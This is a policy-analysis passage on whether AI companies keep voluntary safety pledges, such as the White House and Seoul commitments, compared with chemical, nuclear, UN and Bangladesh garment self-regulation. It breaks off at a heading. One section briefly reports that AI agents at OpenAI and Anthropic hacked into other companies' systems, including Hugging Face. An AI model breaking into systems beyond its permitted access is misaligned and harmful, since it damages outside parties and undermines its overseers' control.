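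Judging by the answers to individual questions, companies seem most likely to keep a promise when they would want to do the same thing anyway. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the American AI safety institute.

The scores measure disclosure, however, so a company can comply and still score low. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company with excellent security might keep the details secret for good reason, and it would receive the same zero as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that every security point went to at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

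The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave companies credit for constructive steps even when other conduct seemed to conflict with those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Some companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the promises, and the researchers did not always agree. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points for information sharing only when a company shared more than it had made public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. No official reviewer exists to decide between the companies' accounts and the researchers'.

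### Does the Frontier Model Forum make its members behave better?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. If membership caused that gap, peer pressure would be a serious alternative to official monitoring.

About three points of the 34-point gap come from how the study scored membership itself. One of its 30 questions, worth 3.3 percentage points, asked whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and the researchers gave credit largely on the basis of Forum membership.

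The members also differ from the other companies in ways unrelated to the Forum. They build many of the most prominent AI models, which attract more attention from journalists, governments and campaigners. Most are very large companies, and even the smaller ones can afford staff to write safety reports. Several of the other companies mainly use or sell models that somebody else developed, and Wang and colleagues think some of the commitments made little sense for them. Size alone doesn't explain the scores, as Apple's result shows, but size combined with a prominent AI business might explain most of the gap.

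Early signatories also scored higher than later ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. Six of those seven companies are Forum members, so the study can hardly separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effect of being the kind of company the White House approached first.

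Inflection AI is the exception, since it signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum. Its score of 36.7% resembles those of the later signatories. This is at most weak evidence that membership matters, because Inflection is only one company and had lost most of its staff by the time the researchers scored it.

Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. A better test would compare the same companies before and after they joined the Forum. Amazon and Meta became members in May 2024, so a researcher could score their documents from early 2024 and from a year later. If their scores improved more than those of similar non-members, that would be evidence of the Forum's influence.

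The Forum also publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks, which could help a member that wants to keep its promises. But the reports don't put pressure on members, and they won't do much to sway one that has decided a promise is too expensive to keep.

Competition seems to have worsened compliance with the most demanding promise, the pledge to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the four companies that weakened this pledge attached conditions about what competitors do. If one developer loosens its limits, the others have a reason to follow. All four companies belong to the Forum, but membership of the same industry body evidently did not prevent them from weakening their pledges.

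### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released three weeks before publishing the model's safety report, was the most prominent attempt to hold a signatory to the Seoul promises on risk assessment and openness. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking those promises. Their complaint better fits Google's 2023 promise to the White House to report publicly on its models' capabilities and safety, but they had an obvious reason to cite an agreement their own government had announced.

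Google's report and its mention of outside testers both appeared in April, well before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter did not prompt either. Google may always have planned to publish the report after an experimental release, or journalists and campaigners may have hurried it along. The disclosure most plausibly due to public pressure is the naming of the British AI Security Institute as a tester, which took about five months.

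The complaint did not resolve when Google should publish its next report. Google did not admit a breach, and there is no public evidence that it lost customers or government business over the matter.

This case had two of the things that reputational pressure needs, because the missing report was easy to see and the people complaining were members of a national parliament. The pressure was weakened because the promise left Google room to argue about what counted as deployment, and because the lawmakers could not penalise the company without the support of ministers.

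Google has since expanded its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute. These additions are worthwhile, but they affect which risks Google considers, not how soon it tells the public about them. In July 2026 the institute gave Google DeepMind a B- for sharing information, placing it among the top three companies. The reviewers still thought the reassuring statements from Google DeepMind's leaders did not match the company's commercial conduct.

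### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was much harder to keep. The company argued that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind less careful competitors. That is reasonable if those competitors would build the same dangerous model soon afterwards. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have made the same argument then, so people who had relied on the promise had some cause to feel misled.

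One of the early critics was the policy director of METR, which had helped Anthropic develop the original version of the policy in 2023, the first framework of its kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recounts that the director saw the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. The director also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger increases gradually and no single step is alarming enough to make a company stop.

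The change did little visible damage to Anthropic's standing in that summer's comparison. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse its decision but gave it a C+, the same overall grade as the previous winter and still the best of the nine. The grade averages six areas of safety, and Anthropic remained strong in several of them. A company that cared mainly about its ranking would have learned that it could drop its most demanding promise and stay in first place.

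By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported the option to slow or pause development. The institute noted that these statements applied only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic had in effect replaced a promise about its own conduct with support for an agreement that did not yet exist.

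The strongest public reaction came nine months after the change. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement mainly accused Anthropic of warning about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause commitments. The center's newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

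The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Some were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Such a broad group is harder to dismiss as a single faction. But its members probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, so the company would find it hard to satisfy them even if it wanted to.

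The statement could be more damaging than earlier criticism because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may worry about its reputation with customers, staff and regulators. A company that sells shares also has to be careful how it describes its safety work, since securities law penalises false statements to investors. It is too early to tell whether the criticism has affected the sale.

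Anthropic does not appear to have restored its promise to pause. It has restrained itself in other ways, by postponing a training run and adopting a 14-day wait before new models do AI research, without waiting for every competitor to do the same. But critics can't easily claim credit for these steps, because Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September and the company may have had technical reasons for postponing the run.

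The pressure fell somewhat unfairly on Anthropic. The November statement was about Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute had also found weakened pledges at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had attracted more criticism partly because it had made such explicit promises and presented itself as unusually careful. Its critics were entitled to hold it to that standard, but other companies might conclude that it is safer to promise less.

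Public criticism of Anthropic also does not address the company's stated reason for the change. If Anthropic dropped the promise because it feared its competitors would not stop, critics would need to put similar pressure on those competitors. They would have to include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments and has little reason to fear a statement by mostly Western academics.

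## What voluntary pledges in other industries show

The Seoul commitments are less than three years old and cover only twenty companies, so their record is not enough to establish how much oversight a voluntary promise needs. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and clothing brands have run voluntary programmes for much longer, and economists have measured what some of them achieved. The five programmes below differ mainly in who checks the members and what a member loses by breaking a promise.

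| Programme | Who checks the members | What a member risks by breaking its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals, 1989) | The companies themselves, with outside certifiers from 2005 | In theory, losing its place in the trade association |
| UN Global Compact (all industries, 2000) | Nobody checks conduct, but an office checks that a report has arrived | Removal from the list of participants for not reporting |
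| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (United States, 1979) | Visiting teams that include staff from other operators | Embarrassment among peers, higher insurance costs, attention from the regulator |
| Bangladesh Accord (clothing, 2013) | Independent inspectors | Arbitration, with an award that courts can enforce |
| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (clothing, 2013) | Inspection firms that the Alliance approved | Expulsion by the other members |

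### Responsible Care before outside checks

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the entire American chemical industry, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt.

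The codes contained more than 100 practices, on matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and dealing with neighbours. They required certain activities but no particular results. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to pursue an "ongoing reduction" of its waste, but it chose the amount. King and Lenox point out that using less paper in the offices could have been enough. The Seoul signatories have similar freedom when they set their own thresholds.

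Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. They collected reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below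 that estimate.

The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and King and Lenox found no sign that membership made them improve faster. In one type of analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, but this test was weak because it depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, and more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

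The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years. Someone who looked only at the members' falling emissions could easily have called the programme a success. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Selection bias

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so those that join may already differ from those that don't. This can skew comparisons between the two groups, a problem researchers call selection bias.

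An invented example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose an industry has ten clean companies, each emitting 2 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and ten dirty ones, each emitting 10 tonnes. Eight of the dirty companies join a pledge because they need the good publicity, and two clean ones join as well. The pledge leads every member to cut its emissions by a quarter.

| Average emissions per company | Members | Non-members |
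|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 8.4 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes |
| After the pledge | 6.3 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes |

A researcher who later compares the two groups would find that members emit 6.3 tonnes and non-members 3.6, and might conclude that the pledge makes companies pollute more. The same comparison can also make a pledge look better than it is. If eight clean companies and two dirty ones had joined, and the pledge had changed nothing, members would average 3.6 tonnes and non-members 8.4, so the pledge would seem to have cut emissions by more than half.

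Comparing the change in each group gives the right answer here only because nothing else happened in the example. In a real industry, regulators might have been about to force the dirty companies to clean up anyway, and a researcher using this comparison would wrongly credit the pledge for the cleanup.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem when studying Responsible Care. They looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey could make the company more likely to join, but it would not by itself make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner. If plants like the one in Louisiana changed after such pressure, the programme was probably responsible.

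Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled roughly four years of ordinary progress. In the earlier version, which covered fewer plants, they had found increases of 7 to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some calculations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version showed that the programme had made members cleaner on average.

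King and Lenox suggested why a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution. Membership makes companies look alike from outside and works as a kind of insurance for a firm that expects criticism. Once the firm has joined, campaigners and regulators may leave it alone, and it can relax its efforts. This depends on outsiders being unable to see what members do, and for a long time they could see little. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine.

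Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

The difference probably arises because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms people downwind. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to learn about safety from each other. AI companies similarly did best on the White House pledges that served their own interests anyway.

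### Responsible Care after certification

The trade association first tried having companies review each other. From 1996, industry peers visited members' headquarters and plants to see how they ran the programme, but the visits were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their telephone survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

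In 2002 the association approved a stricter system that required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Many critics of voluntary programmes had asked for this kind of independent check. The change gave researchers an unusually good chance to compare the same plants before and after audits began.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Other researchers cited a much more encouraging unpublished 2013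 draft of the emissions study as evidence that certification had fixed the programme, but the published version does not support that claim.

Certification may have helped at some plants, even though the effect wasn't detected. One possible reason outside auditors made so little visible difference is that they checked a company's management system, meaning its plans, procedures and records. A plant with excellent paperwork and high emissions could presumably pass. Another possible reason is that the rest of the industry had caught up. Li and colleagues report that by 2002 the association recognised that American regulation had reached the level of its own requirements.

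The first possibility should worry anyone who expects audits to rescue the Seoul commitments, because some safety frameworks demand little.

The association still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports 24% fewer serious process safety events among members since 2017 and more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. Those numbers may well be accurate, but as with the falling emissions of the 1990s, we can't tell whether the programme made a difference without figures for similar plants outside it.

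### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in July 2000 for companies willing to support its principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and later added one on corruption. Its founders wanted to help members learn from each other rather than police them. The Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* states that the initiative lacks "the mandate or resources" to monitor or measure what participants do. When asked in 2010 about expelling unethical companies, the Compact's director, Georg Kell, said that it "does not make judgments".

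The UN Global Compact requires a yearly report, which is more than the Seoul commitments require. The report, called the Communication on Progress, consists of a statement of support from the company's chief executive and either a completed questionnaire or a sustainability report. The Seoul commitments have no reporting template like this questionnaire. The Compact publishes the answers on its website but does not score or rank them, according to its *Communication on Progress Questionnaire*.

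A company that doesn't report loses its place on a fixed timetable. UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026) gives this year's dates:

- Companies could submit from 1 April to 31 July.
- On 1 August the Compact labelled those that had not reported as "non-communicating" on their public profiles.
- They have until 31 December to submit a late report.
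- On 1 January 2027 the Compact will remove the rest.

The Compact carries out this threat. It expelled 657 companies in 2014 (UN Global Compact, 2015). In the second half of that year, it expelled 372, about a tenth of those with a report due. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page now lists 20,671 removals for all reasons, and an older version listed 16,095 for failing to report. These totals include charities, universities and business associations, so the number of companies is lower. The Compact seems to have removed more than 2,300 such bodies in November 2016 alone, by Rasche's calculation from its monthly bulletins (*UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, 2016).

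Many UN Global Compact participants do report. Companies filed 11,529 reports worldwide in 2025, according to UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP*. UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* lists 4,715 others, including many that missed the July 2026 deadline.

Expulsion for bad conduct is much harder. If somebody accuses a member of systematic or egregious abuse, the office passes on the complaint and encourages the two sides to talk. It will remove a company for the abuse itself only as a last resort, and only after the company has admitted it or a court or similar body has found it guilty. The office can also label a company non-communicating if it refuses to discuss the complaint. A member with a poor record can therefore stay for years if it submits its reports and responds to complaints.

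Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested whether members behaved better. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 had joined the Compact. They used data from a commercial ratings firm that scored each company's strengths and concerns separately. Strengths were mostly policies and programmes, such as a recycling scheme or a written human rights policy. Concerns were problems such as substantial emissions, hazardous waste and controversies over labour conditions at suppliers, which cost much more to fix.

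After joining the UN programme, members gained strengths compared with non-members, but they also gained concerns. In Berliner and Prakash's main analysis, members' concerns score worsened by about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely companies' scores usually differ). The worsening was about 0.5 when they compared members only with companies of similar size and profits, and about 0.4 when they also matched by industry. To address selection bias, they also used a method that relied on companies' tendency to copy others in their sector, and members' concerns still worsened. They concluded that members enjoyed the programme's goodwill while making only cheap changes.

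That conclusion goes a little further than the data. Forty-two large American companies are a small group, and a company might join because it expects trouble. Joining could also attract attention from the people who record concerns, although Berliner and Prakash checked for this and found that members' concerns got no more scrutiny than those of other companies. Their results do rule out fairly well a large improvement in areas where change is expensive.

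A later study had a more favorable result for the Compact: membership made companies significantly more likely to reply openly when campaigners accused them of human rights abuses (Thrall, 2021). A reply is of some use to a person trying to find out what happened, but it takes less effort than preventing the abuse.

The Compact gets companies to file documents and enforces nothing else. A similar rule could have struck Seoul signatories from the official list if they never published a framework. But the threat of removal works only if a company values its place. The Compact eventually removed four of the 42 companies in Berliner and Prakash's study for not reporting, which suggests that some large companies didn't care much about staying.

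### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised the industry for failing to learn from earlier incidents and called on it to set and police its own standards. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

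INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, usually for about two weeks. The team combines INPO's own specialists with experienced staff borrowed from other operators. They watch people work, interview them and go through the records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

A poor rating has consequences, even though INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. At an annual meeting, the heads of the companies learn how each other's plants have scored, so the chief executive of a bad plant sits among colleagues who know about the score and understand what it means. The operators also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly run plant therefore pays more for insurance every year, even if nothing goes wrong.

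INPO has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO in 1994, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order.

The companies had unusually good reasons to put up with this. American law makes all reactor operators contribute to compensation after a major accident at any reactor, and a second Three Mile Island might have turned the public against every plant in the country. Most of the companies were also regional monopolies at the time, so they could help each other run reactors more safely without losing customers.

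Safety did improve. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Rees judged INPO highly successful, and he may be right, but nobody can measure its effect the way economists measured Responsible Care's. The commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about concentrated industries in general.

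Outsiders also have to take much of INPO's work on trust, because it keeps its ratings and reports confidential. A public interest group sued the regulator for some of the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep information of this kind secret if companies had supplied it voluntarily. INPO's defenders say that staff would stop being frank with inspectors if their words might be made public. They are probably right, but confidentiality is easier to accept when a public regulator with its own inspectors also oversees the plants.

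### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in the clothing factories inside. Western brands had been sending auditors to Bangladeshi factories for years under their own voluntary codes. Within weeks of the collapse, two international trade union federations and a group of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

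Joining was voluntary, but the Accord was a contract. Each company had to disclose which factories it used, pay towards inspections according to how much it bought, and make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs. It also had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make the repairs. Engineers who worked for the Accord, not for the brands or the factories, inspected about 1,600 factories. The Accord published their reports, with a list of repairs and deadlines for each factory.

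The unions could take a brand to arbitration if they thought it was breaking the agreement, and a court could enforce the arbitrators' decision. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands, accusing them of not doing enough to get repairs finished. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to fix factories. The Seoul commitments give no one a comparable power over the companies that signed them.

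By spring 2018, when the original agreement was about to expire, the Accord reported that factories had completed about 85% of the repairs identified in the first inspections. The figure reached about 90% by the end of the year.

Walmart, Gap, Target and other North American companies had refused to sign, partly because they feared lawsuits at home. In July 2013 they set up a rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered several hundred factories. It also arranged inspections, published results and cut off more than 170 factories that would not make repairs. But unions were not signatories and could not take a brand to arbitration. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

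On those figures the non-binding programme did at least as well as the binding one, which suggests that a pledge can work without legal enforcement. The comparison calls for caution, however. Each organisation reported on its own factories, and the Alliance no longer counted factories it had cut off among its active suppliers. In 2016 labour rights groups complained that the Alliance was describing factories as on track when they had missed deadlines for serious repairs.

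The two programmes also weren't independent. They used similar engineering standards and shared many factories, so some of the Alliance's repairs happened in buildings the Accord was inspecting too. The American brands set up the Alliance while the public was asking why they had not joined the Accord. So a weak programme may perform better next to a strong one than it would alone.

The two were much alike for the factories, since under either one an owner who ignored the engineers could lose his biggest customers. The Accord was stricter towards the brands, but repair rates are only indirect evidence of whether the brands kept their promises.

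Factories that supplied neither group fell under a programme run by the Bangladeshi government with international help. They had completed well under half of their repairs by the time the Alliance closed. These factories are the closest thing to a comparison group, and their low completion rate suggests that pressure from large buyers mattered a lot. But this comparison also has selection bias, because many of the factories were small subcontractors whose owners had less money for sprinklers and fire doors.

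### Which features go with better results

The programmes with better records had somebody who could penalise a member or factory without its permission. In the nuclear industry, the regulator could do this and, to a lesser extent, so could the insurer. In Bangladesh, buyers could penalise factories, and arbitrators could penalise brands. Looking back on the research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also says that effective programmes face outside pressure, whether from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have clear and impartial evaluation, often by a third party.

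Specific promises probably matter as much. An engineer can see whether a factory has installed a fire door, but nobody could say whether a chemical company had met a code that let the company decide how much to pollute. Certifiers later had to work with management standards. This may be why inspectors in Bangladesh achieved so much more than certifiers did in the American chemical industry, although the factories also had much more obvious faults to fix.

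Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits, fit this reading only loosely. Of those Berliner and Prakash summarise, one found that certified American plants complied better with clean air law, while another found no improvement in how British sites met their regulatory duties. Outside auditing seems to help in some places and not in others, and researchers do not have a good explanation for the difference.

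Economists could measure the effects of Responsible Care and the Global Compact fairly well because thousands of companies did not join, and they found mostly poor results. INPO and the Accord had good results, but these are more open to dispute because there is no proper comparison group. The evidence that self-reporting does little to change expensive behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy.

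### Where AI companies differ

Twenty signatories are too few for a study like King and Lenox's. Companies that did not sign, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, work under different laws and pressures, so they would make a poor comparison group. The nuclear industry presents the same problem. Researchers may never be able to separate the effect of the commitments from everything else that happened after May 2024.

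Having few companies can also be an advantage. Rees gave this as one reason for INPO's success, since members of a small group can watch each other and know that one member's disaster will hurt them all. AI companies also share a reputation, but they lack the regional monopolies that nuclear operators had. A nuclear operator in 1985 could spend an extra month on safety without losing customers, but an AI developer that does so may find that a competitor has released a better model. Competition law is another obstacle, because it often limits the penalties that companies in an industry can agree to impose on each other. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association was lenient.

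AI also changes much faster than these industries. The engineers in Bangladesh could inspect a factory staircase in 2014 and check the same staircase again in 2018. Chemical plants made similar products throughout the ten years that King and Lenox studied. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, and its developer may have rewritten the safety framework by then, as Anthropic has done several times. An inspection every two years, which suits a reactor, would miss entire generations of models, and the three years between Responsible Care certificates would miss more.

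The hardest difference to overcome is in what can be measured. King and Lenox judged chemical companies by their routine emissions, which every large plant had to report each year, because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a particular firm. The Seoul commitments are about severe harms that have mostly not happened, and a company could take terrible risks for years without causing one. AI has no agreed equivalent of a yearly emissions figure. Test results for dangerous capabilities come closest, but companies choose many of the tests themselves, and a good score may mean only that the test was too easy.

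The evidence that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, wasn't working came from outside the programme. Congress had required companies to report their emissions, and independent researchers analysed the data. King and Lenox noted that they had studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate public reporting rules, and that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

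## AI pledges that gained reporting forms, auditors or regulators

Other AI agreements have some of the oversight that the Seoul commitments lack. The G7 countries added a standard questionnaire to their voluntary code for AI developers, and in September 2026 six American companies promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors. So far, penalties have come only from laws in the European Union and a few American states.

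| Arrangement | Fixed format | Who receives the reports | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | OECD questionnaire | The public | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | None announced | A committee of the company's board | Auditors the company hires | Nothing announced |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Promised for test results | The public, for results that are not sensitive | National authorities and independent evaluators, in principle | Nothing |
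| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | None announced | Nobody announced | Nobody announced | Nothing announced |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Set contents for frameworks and model reports | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office | Fines, if the company has also broken the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Set topics for frameworks | The public and a state emergency office | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
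| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Set topics for frameworks | The public and a state AI office | The state AI office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, more for repeat violations |

### The G7's questionnaire

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, including Britain, that also works with the EU. It started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that October its leaders published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. These include testing models for risks, reporting publicly on what models can and can't do, and protecting model weights. The governments also promised in the document to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" with the OECD's help.

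Britain had therefore agreed, seven months before Seoul, that somebody should monitor a voluntary AI code. This is some of the best evidence that leaving a monitoring body out of the Seoul commitments was a choice. Like the AI summits, the G7 has no permanent secretariat, so it borrowed the OECD's staff.

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with companies in the summer of 2024, during Italy's presidency, and launched the final version in February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The questionnaire did not yet exist at the time of the Seoul summit, but the hosts could have made the same promise to create one.

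The questionnaire has seven sections, on topics ranging from identifying risks and securing systems to research and benefits for society. Organisations explain, for example, how they define and classify risks, how they test for them, and whether they use independent experts. The OECD publishes the answers online, and participants are supposed to update them every year.

Twenty organisations had answered by September 2025, when the OECD published its first analysis. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese telecoms companies such as NTT and KDDI. The OECD found that large technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. This may well be true, but the OECD does not audit the answers, and large firms have more people to write good ones.

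Most answers in Hiroshima process reports are free text, so two companies can answer the same question in very different detail. A company that skips a year faces no penalty, which makes the process laxer about missed reports than the UN Global Compact.

A questionnaire for the Seoul commitments would have had the same weaknesses, but even if no one had checked the answers, it would have shown which of the sixteen companies had nothing to report.

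### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. All six had agreed to the Seoul commitments. According to The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026), the administration was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

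The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking. "Independent auditors" would assess whether the systems work as intended, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports. The promise of auditors goes further than the Seoul text, under which a company only has to explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders.

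The September document had no dates. The companies agreed to some in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
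- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

These deadlines are easy to check if the companies announce what they have done. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan pointed out, and none of the listed deadlines is for publishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report the following autumn, have its board committee keep the report confidential, and still have met every deadline.

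Each company will also hire its own auditor, who may hesitate to write a damning report if they want the contract renewed. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but the law sets the accounting rules, and an auditor who approves false figures can lose the right to practise. AI auditors have no agreed standard to apply and no comparable licence to lose.

Reporters disagree about how binding the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them binding but added that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan called the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate. The White House announced no means of enforcement in September, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Duball reported. Trump also doubted that outsiders could do much: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out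 and get into these models."

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a government task force that follows up on the Joint Commitment. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter in October and told companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Within about nine weeks of the signing, the task force had turned four undated promises into five dated ones. No office did anything similar for the Seoul commitments.

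But the task force answers to the president, and could lose interest or receive other orders. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the pledge as a path towards self-regulation, with some questions unanswered. But Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on technology and society, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The New York Times, citing emails it had seen, had just reported that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent auditor with access to such emails could have raised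 the alarm earlier, but only if somebody outside management read the audit.

In August the administration agreed with leading AI companies on a separate voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune (2026), and smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Unlike the Seoul commitments, this arrangement has an official reviewer, but outsiders can't tell which promises the reviewer is supposed to check.

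### The Paris Call

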